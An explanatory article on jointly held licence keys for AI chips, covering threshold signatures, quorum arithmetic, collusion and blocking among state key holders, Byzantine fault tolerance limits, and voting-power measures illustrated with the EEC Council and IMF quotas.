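# Collusion, coercion and capture among holders of jointly controlled AI chip keys

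## What jointly held AI chip keys would control

Jointly held AI chip keys are a proposed way of governing advanced AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Each chip would need a current licence, which is a signed digital permission that expires, and would stop or slow down without one. Several states or institutions would share the power to sign licences, or to change the rules built into the chips, so that none of them could do so alone. Each party that controls a share of the signing power is a holder. The quorum is the number of holders who must agree to produce a valid signature, and a k-of-n system has n holders and a quorum of k.

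Joint control of the keys appeals to people who think AI may become as dangerous as nuclear technology and who doubt that any government would trust a rival with an off-switch for its own computers. Sharing the keys protects against one untrustworthy holder, but it may not protect against enough holders colluding or giving way to the same pressure. Nobody has built such a multi-party system for AI chips, so the evidence comes from designs, theory and older institutions with similar features, including international organisations, sanctions regimes, regulatory agencies and proof-of-stake networks (blockchains whose members vote in proportion to the money they have deposited).

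### How a licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit-level licence mechanism. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

A block begins by generating a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner would probably pass on to the authoriser, meaning whoever holds the signing key. To approve further use, the authoriser signs the nonce, and the signed reply is the licence. If the signature is valid, the block raises a stored counter called the usage allowance. Every operation lowers the counter by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip's calculations fail. The counter starts from zero whenever the chip powers on, so any unused allowance is lost in a restart. An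 owner can't use the same licence twice, because a licence for an old nonce fails the check against a new one, and the nonce is 128 bits long, so it practically never repeats.

The check relies on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check those signatures but cannot make them, so anyone may see it. Petrie's design builds the public key permanently into the circuit and leaves the private key with the authoriser, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds nothing they could use to forge a licence. The thief would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

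In this cycle, the chip stops unless permission arrives. The designers chose this default over sending a "stop" message because an owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the message, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out. A smuggled chip may also be shielded in an unknown place with no internet connection.

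This lets the authoriser turn machines off by refusing to sign, and delay can have the same effect. A deadlock among the holders of a licence key therefore shuts machines down rather than preserving the status quo, as it would in most institutions. How soon this happens depends on how long each licence lasts. Petrie suggests a validity of days, long enough to find another channel if the network fails. The effect also depends on what an unlicensed chip can still do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

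### Sharing one key

The device uses the same mathematics to check a signature whether one official or twenty governments control the signing. There are two common ways to share that control among several holders. In a multisignature system, each holder has a separate key, and the device counts valid signatures until it reaches the required number, k. In a threshold signature system, the holders have shares of a single key, and at least k of them must take part to produce a single signature.

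*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a proposal for controlling what software robots may install, uses a list of separate signatures because that is the simplest arrangement. Threshold schemes such as FROST produce one compact signature, but the holders must exchange messages both to create the key and to sign. The compact form would suit chips because each tiny security block would need to check only one signature. However, a basic threshold signature does not show who signed, as a list does, so a holder who helped to approve something forbidden could deny it.

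Key shares are based on secret sharing, which can be illustrated with a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and a line crosses the vertical axis at 7 with a randomly chosen slope, say 3. Three holders each receive one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. This is a 2-of-3 system. For a larger quorum of k holders, the line is replaced by a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes it exactly true that fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the secret.

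In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to compute a piece of the signature, and the pieces are combined without ever reassembling the key. No one needs to know the complete key at the start either. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), which concerns statements that become public only after enough people have joined them, describes trustees who jointly create an encryption key and keep one share each, so that no central operator ever holds all of it.

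### The powers a key can carry

"Control of the keys" can mean at least five powers. A design may give these powers to different holders or set a different quorum for each.

| Power | What a quorum's signature does | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing licences | Chips run for another period | Chips stop or slow down when the allowance runs out |
| Denying one user | That user's chips keep running | That user's chips stop while others continue |
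| Changing the chips' rules | New limits apply to every chip that installs them | The old rules stay until they expire |
| Extending existing rules | The current rules stay valid for longer | If nobody has agreed new rules, chips lock or fall back to a restricted mode |
| Changing who holds keys | Holders join or leave, or the quorum changes | The present holders stay |

A licence need not cover everything a chip does. Petrie and colleagues allow for licences required only for very large training runs, and for approval of a single run. They contrast all such licences with rules, which would generally be the same for everyone and so give the rule-makers little power over any particular actor. But a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt one country in particular. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that whoever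 held a controlling share of votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

Rules reach the chip as firmware, the low-level software that controls how it operates. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved firmware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this feature as a prerequisite for the verification methods it considers. Whoever approves firmware by signing it therefore decides what the chips may compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update could change how the chip accepts later updates, so signers may also be able to change the signing rules. Unless the design prevents it, a quorum of key holders could then expel a holder or lower the number of signatures required.

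Petrie's off-switch is more rigid, since nobody can alter a public key built into a circuit. The holders of a threshold key could still replace members of their group by issuing new shares of the same private key. But the old shares would still work, so any k former holders who had kept theirs could go on signing.

The power to extend existing rules is meant to limit the disruption when key holders don't sign new ones. If firmware expires every three months, for example, and the holders cannot agree on a replacement, every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires all holders to sign new firmware, but they would let some fraction of them, such as a majority, extend the current version.

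Requiring more governments to sign a licence makes it harder to approve forbidden activity but easier to block the chips from running. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one of a set of governments could sign, and others that would need a majority or all of them. If one signature is enough, no government can shut down another's chips alone, because any other member can supply the licence. But a single government can also keep forbidden activity running. Wrongful signing is when a quorum of holders approves something the agreement forbids, and here the quorum is one. If every government must sign, wrongful signing becomes much harder, but a single refusal stops the chips.

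### Where the proposals come from and how far they have got

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an early version of this idea, called "shareable execution control". Critch and Krueger imagined two institutes, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology, granting one another some control over its use. Their simplest example was a computer that runs only after several users have entered passwords. They warned that anyone able to shut down a system on which society depends could abuse the threat of doing so. They wanted only highly secure and trustworthy institutions to have such access, and thought it should probably be revocable.

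Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI chips. The parties would share a "start switch" for large training runs, and the chips would begin work only once all of them had signed the workload. They cited as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that more than one authorised person must open. They called the proposal speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios could justify it. They thought it would make it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. They also noted that voters would need to know what a training run involves, which its developer may have good reasons to keep secret.

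Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, included multi-party control in a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This control is meant partly to discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip would be useless without the parties' approval.

Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues give more detail in a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to check what the chip does and restrict it if necessary. In the part on international uses, Aarne and Petrie see a use for refusal as well as a danger. They suggest that if each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power, states that lag behind in AI would have leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A threat to withhold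 signatures could therefore be an abuse of the system or its intended use, depending on what the parties agreed beforehand.

These controls are still only proposals. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest of four classes, "speculative", stating that no prototype exists. Unsolved questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not answer, how to choose the signatories and how much delay their approval would add. Ansari put off-switches in general one class higher, among mechanisms that are plausible but still need research and development. Some of the parts are already in commercial use. For example, the H100 verifies signed firmware when it starts.

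Research papers from later in 2026 do not appear to report a prototype either. *Resourced Authority* (2026), published in August, proposes signed licences with a computing budget and an expiry date. Its options for custody of the signing key include a regulator, an escrow agent, and a threshold key shared among stakeholder representatives. It treats whoever holds the key as the governing authority, which makes custody a political choice as much as a technical one. Legislation is less closely related to joint key control. The US Chip Security Act concerns the tracking of chips' locations. Lawmakers were considering it for the annual defence bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

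The technical literature often does not address how key holders behave. Petrie treats how authorisers reach their decisions as out of scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and excludes friction over sovereignty.

### Stolen keys and misused keys

Petrie's analysis of the signing keys is mainly about attackers. An attacker might steal the private key and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of it, after which the chips could never run again. The remedies are backups in several places, strict control of physical access, specialised hardware for storing keys and, against theft, a quorum, which means a thief has to succeed against several independent holders. In all these cases the holders are victims who want the system to work as agreed.

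Those defences do little when the holders themselves misuse their shares. Nobody has to break in, because the storage hardware responds to its rightful user, and the resulting signature passes every check a chip can make. In the plainest case, collusion, holders agree among themselves to sign, or to refuse, for their own benefit. A holder may also act for an outsider in return for a side payment, such as money, aid or trade access. Under coercion, a holder signs or refuses because someone threatens harm. In capture, a public body regularly serves the industry it oversees instead of its mandate, which can happen without an offer or a threat. Sastry and colleagues list attempts at capture among the risks of giving governments more control over computing power.

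Raising the quorum may protect less against collusion, coercion and capture than against theft. For each key added to the quorum, a thief has to break into one more vault, but a powerful state whose dependent allies hold the other keys may only have to ask one more of them.

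## How many holders it takes to sign, block or split the system

In a k-of-n system, wrongful signing takes k holders, because a chip accepts the signature of any quorum. Blocking takes n − k + 1 holders, a group called a blocking set. If n − k holders refuse, the remaining k can still sign, but one more refusal leaves them a signature short. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so if the number of holders is fixed, raising k by one means that wrongful signing takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer.

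*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the polynomial method of sharing keys and described this trade-off, pointing out that a suitable k and n let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority stop it. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's cheques need three executives' cards, so a dishonest executive must find two accomplices. For guarding keys, Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which means that signing and blocking take the same number of holders. In a 3-of-5 system, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key from the other three, while a thief who has copied two of those three learns nothing about the key.

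| System | Holders needed for wrongful signing (k) | Holders needed to block (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-n | 1 | n |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 |
| n-of-n | n | 1 |

Three holders can block a 3-of-5, 5-of-7 or 7-of-9 system, because each step up adds two holders and two required signatures. Moving from 3-of-5 to 7-of-9 therefore raises the number of holders needed for wrongful signing from three to seven without lowering the number needed to block. It still makes blocking easier in one way, because anyone trying to assemble a blocking set has more holders to choose from. There are 10 possible groups of three among five holders, 35 among seven and 84 among nine.

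Systems already in use have small quorums. Sigstore, a project for signing software and checking where it came from, has five holders of its root keys and by default requires three of them to sign. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* covers the key at the root of the internet's system for authenticating domain names. Three of seven officers, drawn from organisationally separate parties, must take part to activate the hardware that stores the key. Five would have to refuse to block activation, so the rule favours keeping the system running. Neither arrangement divides power among rival governments.

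### When refusal switches chips off

How much harm holders can do by blocking a signature depends on what happens when nobody signs. Under a licence system, the chips stop working, so any group large enough to block a licence can also disable the chips. If a licence needs signatures from five of seven holders, three can turn machines off by refusing to sign, and five can keep a forbidden project running by signing. If any one holder can issue a licence, all of them must refuse to disable a chip.

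A high quorum has the opposite effect if chips run until they receive a signed order to stop. A 5-of-7 quorum for stop orders would require five holders to disable a chip, and three could protect a forbidden project by refusing to sign. A high quorum therefore protects chip owners from a hostile shutdown in this design, but exposes them to one if chips need signed permission to run. Designers have to decide whether they fear a hostile shutdown or a protected forbidden project more before they can say whether a quorum is "strict".

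Each licence in Petrie's off-switch works for only one circuit, so a group of holders large enough to block signing could approve licences for its allies and refuse them to a rival. Backups of the keys would not prevent this, because a holder who is unwilling to sign will not use the backup either.

Signing and blocking also differ in timing. A wrongful licence takes effect at once, and nobody can revoke it before it expires. A block takes effect only when existing allowances are spent, and the blockers must then keep refusing to sign at every renewal. In a 5-of-7 system with exactly three blockers, the other four need to win back only one of them. Longer licences give the four more time, but they also prolong the effect of a wrongful licence.

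### Two valid updates at once

Disloyal holders can also do damage without a quorum of their own. They can help approve two conflicting updates, both validly signed, so that some chips run under one set of rules and others under another.

The procedure sketched in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* shows why the chips would not detect this. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the signatures attached to it. It ignores signers who are not on its list, counts each of the others once, and accepts the update when the count reaches k. This check covers one update at a time and includes no record of what the same signers have approved elsewhere.

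*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021), a paper on keeping computers in agreement when some of them misbehave, describes how one dishonest machine, A, can split a group of three. A tells B, which is honest, that it supports one proposal and tells C, which is also honest, that it supports another. B and C each count two votes out of three, so they carry out different proposals. If A, B and C were governments in a 2-of-3 system, one disloyal government could divide the chips in the same way, but it would take two to sign something wrongfully.

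The defence against a split is to make quorums overlap. Any two quorums of k holders, drawn from n, share at least 2k − n holders. In a 5-of-7 system, two quorums need ten signatures from seven holders, so at least three holders must sign twice. A loyal holder signs only one of two conflicting updates, so the split succeeds only if everyone in the overlap is disloyal. *Secret Quorums* (2024) gives the equivalent case in digital money. Someone who tries to spend the same balance twice needs two quorums of validators. These share at least one honest validator, who will not approve both payments.

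Splitting therefore takes at least 2k − n disloyal holders, which is one in a 3-of-5 system, three in a 5-of-7 system and five in a 7-of-9 system. The other signers can be loyal but deceived. In the 5-of-7 case, three disloyal holders could get two loyal ones to sign the first update and the other two to sign the second. If k is no more than half of n, splitting requires no disloyal holders, since two separate groups can each form a quorum and approve different things in good faith.

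### Why two disloyal holders call for seven

Let f be the number of disloyal holders that the system must withstand. They might sign twice, or they might refuse to sign at all, and each possibility sets a limit on the quorum:

- Safety: 2k − n > f, so that any two quorums share at least one loyal holder.
- Availability: k ≤ n − f, so that the loyal holders can form a quorum without the others.

*Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (Gnan, Kapitza and Berger, 2026) states the same two requirements for networks of computers. Safety requires k to be greater than (n + f)/2. A quorum can meet both requirements only if (n + f)/2 is less than n − f, which simplifies to n > 3f. Because n and f are whole numbers, n must be at least 3f + 1.

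For f = 2, this gives seven holders. The quorum must then be more than 4.5 and at most 5, so 5-of-7 is the only choice. Six holders would not be enough. With a quorum of four, the two disloyal holders could be the only members two quorums share, which would let them split the system. With a quorum of five, they could block it. The same arithmetic applies to the test network of Gnan and colleagues, which has 16 computers, can withstand five faulty ones and has a standard quorum of 11.

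*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) derives the same limit from the number of replies a system can wait for. A "Byzantine" machine is one that may behave in any way, including lying. If f of the n machines may be faulty and never answer, the system has to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the silent machines may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies may have come from faulty machines. The n − 2f honest replies must still outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

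A government that misses a signing deadline creates the same uncertainty, since it may be obstructing or still waiting for its cabinet. The result depends on messages having no guaranteed delivery time. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. Nobody can separate the interests of allied governments in that way.

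A system can have fewer holders if it does not need to prevent conflicting approvals. The f disloyal holders must be too few to reach the signing threshold k, so k > f, and the n − f loyal holders must be able to reach it, so k ≤ n − f. Together these require only n ≥ 2f + 1. For f = 2, the smallest such system is 3-of-5. Preventing a split as well requires two more holders and two more signatures, or 5-of-7.

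The smaller system is enough for most licences, because permission for one chip does not contradict permission for another. Licences that draw on a shared limit are the exception. If an agreement capped the total of the computing budgets in *Resourced Authority*'s licences, two quorums could each allocate the same remaining budget. Changes to rules and membership need the stronger protection. A split over membership could leave two groups with equally valid claims to control the chips.

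Lowering the quorum can also let a failed update through. Suppose an update needs five signatures and gets only four. If the holders later lower the quorum to four, a chip that applies only the current rule will accept that update. If they raise the quorum instead, chips may reject updates that were valid when the holders approved them. Gnan and colleagues met both problems in their software. They solved them by tying each decision to the quorum rule in force at the time and always checking it against that rule.

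### Making double signing impossible

Special hardware can reduce the number of holders needed to tolerate f dishonest ones from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* describes a counter inside each machine that gives every proposal the next number in sequence. A dishonest machine can't attach the same number to two different proposals, and honest machines reject a message if its number breaks the sequence. Two quorums may have only a dishonest machine in common, but the counter prevents that machine from sending them conflicting proposals under the same number.

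This requires both preventing contradictions and letting members check who originally sent a forwarded message. *Recipe* (2025), which adapts simpler agreement protocols to dishonest machines, draws on a 2012 proof that both are needed. A list of separate signatures allows that check, but with an ordinary threshold signature the holders would also have to keep signed records of their exchanges.

*Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a system needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f disloyal ones, unless at least 2f + 1 members have a component that cannot misbehave. In a 3-of-5 system built to withstand two disloyal holders, all five would need that component.

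Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each state would keep its signing key inside a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not produce two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to future research. But the holders themselves would have physical access to these processors, and *Technical Options* concludes that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best secure enclosures available today. A 5-of-7 system does not rely on that hardware to prevent a split, which is a good reason to accept its extra holders.

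Public logs are a weaker safeguard but easier to build. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) discusses logs of published software in which outside auditors compare the entries they have seen to check whether different people have been given different versions of the log. Such a log for chip rules would expose a split only if both updates were entered in it, and holders who meant to run one in secret would leave it out.

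### Unanimous approvers and expiring rules

An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's study contains the most detailed proposal for changing chip rules. Each update would need signatures from all the approvers, a small set of major states or blocs. The manufacturer would install their public keys when assembling the device. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

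The main alternative is a vote in which any k of the n votes are enough to approve an update, perhaps with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this unless each has enough votes to block an update alone. They give that number as n − k, but it is n − k + 1. In a 5-of-7 vote, a state with two votes can't block anything because the other five are a quorum, so it needs three. The error does not affect their conclusion that major states would bargain for an effective veto.

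Approval alone does not put a rule into effect, because an owner who dislikes an update can decline to install it. Aarne and Petrie prevent this by giving each version an expiry date. Early versions might last a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and later ones longer. If AI development sped up, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, is based on the same principle that trust should expire unless renewed.

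States could instead report which version their chips run and face retaliation if they fall behind. A state could then delay installation until the others have updated, leaving only its chips able to break the new rules. *Technical Options* describes another approach, in which each periodic licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. If licences last three months, owners could ignore a new rule for up to that long. The holders who sign licences would then decide when a rule becomes compulsory, even if a different group wrote it.

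Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. An approver that refuses to sign would otherwise just keep the old rules in place, but with expiry its refusal eventually locks every chip, so it can demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie are especially concerned about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Such an approver could shut down everyone else's computing and keep its own by refusing all updates.

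### Extending the old rules

The proposed remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules. Choosing this fraction brings back the trade-off between signing and blocking. If one signature is enough, no single approver can block an extension, but any approver can cheat. For example, all of them might sign a stricter update, and one might then secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that an update exists.

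The Update Framework protects against a related "freeze attack", in which an attacker keeps a device on outdated software without its user's knowledge. But here the chip's owner participates willingly and will not report the problem.

With three blocs, a majority is two, so two would have to conspire to extend the old rules in secret. But two could also refuse any extension until the third met their demands. If the extension covered all chips, carrying out this threat would lock the two blocs' own machines too. The threat would be most believable if they depended on AI less than the third bloc did, or could bypass the lock. Requiring all three signatures would again let each bloc make this threat alone.

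The counting method used for splits shows how many disloyal approvers the majority rule can withstand. Suppose an extension needs signatures from e of the n approvers. Every approver has signed the new update, so anyone who secretly extends the old one has signed both. A secret extension therefore takes e disloyal approvers, and blocking an extension takes n − e + 1. To prevent f disloyal approvers from doing either, e must be greater than f and no greater than n − f, which is possible if n is at least 2f + 1. Three approvers with a two-signature extension can withstand one disloyal approver, and five with a three-signature extension can withstand two.

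This is fewer than the 3f + 1 holders that an ordinary vote on new rules would need. Fewer are enough because approval must be unanimous, so every loyal approver takes part in the new update and none can unknowingly extend the old one. However, a single refusal blocks any new rule. An extension that loyal approvers signed before the new update was agreed also remains valid until it expires, so extensions need to be short.

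Aarne and Petrie suggest two safeguards against secret extensions besides the numbered signatures. Chips could report their firmware version remotely, and they could refuse to return to an older version. A government could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre. Other states might ask it to prove that it had signed no extension, but according to *Technical Options*, this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

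### For and against the veto

The case for giving each approver a veto is that no mechanism can guarantee neutral rules, but a veto lets a state refuse a rule that would single it out. New rules then have to reflect real agreement about a danger. A veto for each approver may also be the only arrangement that leading AI powers would accept, since any other would let their rivals outvote them. Aarne and Petrie consider a stronger version, in which AI development continues only while all major parties consent. They think this would be more practical if it applied to chips used for research, while chips that run existing services followed separate basic rules.

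The main objection to requiring unanimity is that it gives control to the approver least worried about the risk. Suppose five approvers agree on the yearly chance of an AI disaster but would support a new limit only when that chance reached 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. A 3-of-5 vote would pass the limit at 5%, a 4-of-5 vote at 10%, and a unanimous vote only at 20%. Adding another approver could raise that last figure but never lower it. Aarne and Petrie also expect a larger group to take longer to agree, which matters if the technology is changing quickly.

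If each approver can veto continued operation, the most cautious one decides instead. If all five had to agree to renew the chips' licences, that approver would refuse once the risk passed 1%, and the machines would stop. An approver might also refuse for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a trade dispute. Shamir warned that individual vetoes could paralyse any group of mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests.

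Letting a majority extend the old rules removes much of this second problem, because those rules can continue while the approvers argue. This doesn't help a state that urgently needs the rules to change. If one approver discovered a flaw that unlocked its own chips, it could veto the repair while a majority kept the faulty version running. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of one state escaping the rules this way could make the arrangement unacceptable to others. A supermajority could install the repair without that state's consent, but it could also impose a rule meant to hold that state back. Aarne and Petrie think states might still agree to a supermajority if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be outvoted.

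## How a bloc gains control with fewer keys than the quorum

A signature counts toward the quorum even if the holder would have preferred to refuse. Suppose nine governments hold keys and any five can sign. Five of the nine belong to an alliance whose members have promised to follow its majority, and always do. If three of the allies want to license a forbidden project, the other two must also sign, which completes the quorum. The project then goes ahead even if the other six governments all oppose it. The same three can also block any licence, because blocking takes five refusals and the other two allies must refuse with them.

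One pact can sit inside another. If the three governments have agreed to follow the majority among themselves, two of them can commit the third, and the three can then commit the alliance. Even a bloc too small to form a quorum reduces the number of willing holders needed. If three of the nine holders agree to vote with the majority among them, two of them control three signatures and need only two more from outside, so four willing holders can produce the required five signatures.

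The table shows how many holders must be willing to sign or block when a bloc is just large enough to do so alone and all its members follow the bloc's majority.

| System | To sign, no bloc | To sign, with a bloc | To block, no bloc | To block, with a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Raising the quorum from five to seven of the nine holders gives some protection against an alliance of five. Three of the alliance's members would still control its five signatures, but they would also have to persuade two of the four outsiders to sign. However, any three holders could then block a decision, and if those three had a pact to act by majority, two of them could block it by binding the third.

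Such an alliance lasts only while its outvoted members keep their promise. Each has its own share of the key and could refuse at the last moment, so they need a reason to keep it, such as a treaty or military protection. A bloc that shares a single key avoids this problem if any three of its five members can use the key, because the other two can't block them by refusing to sign.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes letting smaller states act as one approver, which would deliberately create a bloc of this kind. If 20 states shared the approver's key and decided by majority, 11 could approve a new rule on behalf of all 20, and any 10 could veto it for the whole world. The bloc's internal voting rule therefore matters as much as the agreement's quorum. Aarne and Petrie also consider dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives,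 but expect states to make their representatives vote together.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, already has nested representation. Ethiopia has 0.09% of its votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that one director represents Ethiopia and 16 other African countries on the executive board, which runs the Fund from day to day, and holds 1.40% of the votes. If the director casts all those votes one way, the votes of a country that lost the argument within the group count toward the side it opposed.

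### Measuring the power of a vote

Holders may also have unequal numbers of votes. In a threshold system, a government with four votes could hold four shares of the key. Its percentage of the votes is then a poor guide to its influence, and theorists have devised two main measures of voting power.

In the Banzhaf index, a coalition is any group of holders, and it wins if its votes reach the quorum. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without it. A holder's score is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical, and its index is that score divided by the total for all holders. With n holders, dividing the score instead by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the others can vote, gives the chance that this holder's vote decides the result if each of the others tosses a coin.

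When n holders join a coalition one at a time, the holder whose votes bring the total up to the quorum is pivotal. A holder's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all n! orders in which it is pivotal. If a holder's votes would bring a group of s others up to the quorum, it is pivotal in the s!(n − s − 1)! orders in which exactly that group joins before it.

Suppose three holders, A, B and C, have 4, 4 and 1 votes, and the quorum is 5. The winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody is critical in ABC, because any two can win without the third. Each holder is therefore critical in two of the six cases where a holder is critical, which gives it a Banzhaf index of one third. The holders can join in six different orders, and the second to join is always pivotal. Each holder comes second in two of the six, so its Shapley–Shubik index is also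 one third.

C has a ninth of the votes but as much power as A. If A wants a licence signed, it can turn to either B or C, and C will probably ask for less if the favour a government expects grows with its size. C might realise that its vote is worth as much as B's and ask for more, but A can then go to B. Studies of foreign aid and United Nations votes have looked for payments of this kind.

The choice of index depends partly on what is at stake. *Brexit* (2018), a study of power in the Council of the European Union, prefers the Shapley–Shubik index for "P-power", a member's expected share of the prize decided by a vote. The Banzhaf index more closely measures influence over the decision itself. For chip keys, the Shapley–Shubik index is therefore more relevant to what a holder could earn from its signature, and the Banzhaf index to its influence over whether a chip gets its licence.

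Small changes to the rules can give a holder power or take it away. If the quorum in the example rises to six, C can no longer reach it with just A or B, and its power falls to zero. If a fourth holder, D, then joins with one vote and the quorum stays at six, C and D together can reach it with either A or B. C's Banzhaf index rises to one sixth, even though its share of the votes has fallen from a ninth to a tenth.

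### A seat without power

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave Luxembourg a vote that could never change the outcome. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority needed 12 of the 17 votes.

As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains, every other member had an even number of votes. Luxembourg's single vote could change a result only if the others' votes came to exactly 11, which is impossible with even numbers. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) reduces the rule to four minimal winning coalitions, meaning winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and none of the four includes Luxembourg. They are the three large countries together, or any two of them with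 both Belgium and the Netherlands.

The Banzhaf scores can be worked out by hand. France is critical when the other countries in favour have at least 8 votes but fewer than 12. Leaving Luxembourg aside, five combinations qualify: West Germany and Italy alone, those two with either Belgium or the Netherlands, and either one with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg can vote either way in each, which doubles France's score to 10. Belgium is critical only when exactly two large countries and the Netherlands are in favour. There are three such combinations, and Luxembourg's vote again doubles the score, to 6. The six countries' scores add up to 42.

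| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

Raising or lowering the quorum by one vote would have given Luxembourg some power. With a quorum of 11, it could have completed a coalition of two large countries and one medium-sized one. With a quorum of 13, it could have completed any of the four coalitions that won at 12. The flaw was hard to see from the weights. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits Brams and Affuso with probably the first academic demonstration of it, in 1976, after the rule had lapsed. A small state offered one vote in a chip agreement should do this calculation before signing.

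### A veto made by weights

Weighted votes can also give one member a veto, as they do at the IMF. Each member's votes there depend mainly on its quota, or core financial commitment. Major decisions need 85% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service, in *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), puts the United States' share at 16.49%, so all the other members together have 83.51% and cannot pass such a decision without it. The United States would lose this veto if its share fell to 15%. It has no veto over most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan programme, because those need only half the votes.

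A proposed increase in IMF quotas shows the effect of such a veto. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the voting power backed a 50% increase for every member (IMF, 2023). The American governor must have been among them, since the others do not have that much voting power between them. But the increase takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing, and the United States needs approval from Congress to consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 of the 191 members, holding 72.78% of the quotas, had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States has 17.42%, so even if every other member consented, the total would reach only 82.58%.

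In April 2026, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that Congress had still not approved the IMF quota increase, although Treasury secretaries under both Biden and Trump had supported it. Some Republicans thought the deal favoured China because it envisaged a later shift of quotas towards large emerging economies. The IMF's board extended the deadline to 15 November 2026, and in mid-October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still asking Congress to approve the increase, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Congress took five years to approve the previous quota agreement, from 2010.

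Here too, a smaller group inside one holder controlled the result. The executive branch voted for the increase, but the legislature held it up by not acting. A government that needs its parliament's permission to sign a chip rule could block it in the same way, without deciding to refuse. The IMF could keep lending during the delay because members extended most of their temporary loans, but chips whose rules had expired would stop or fall back to a restricted mode.

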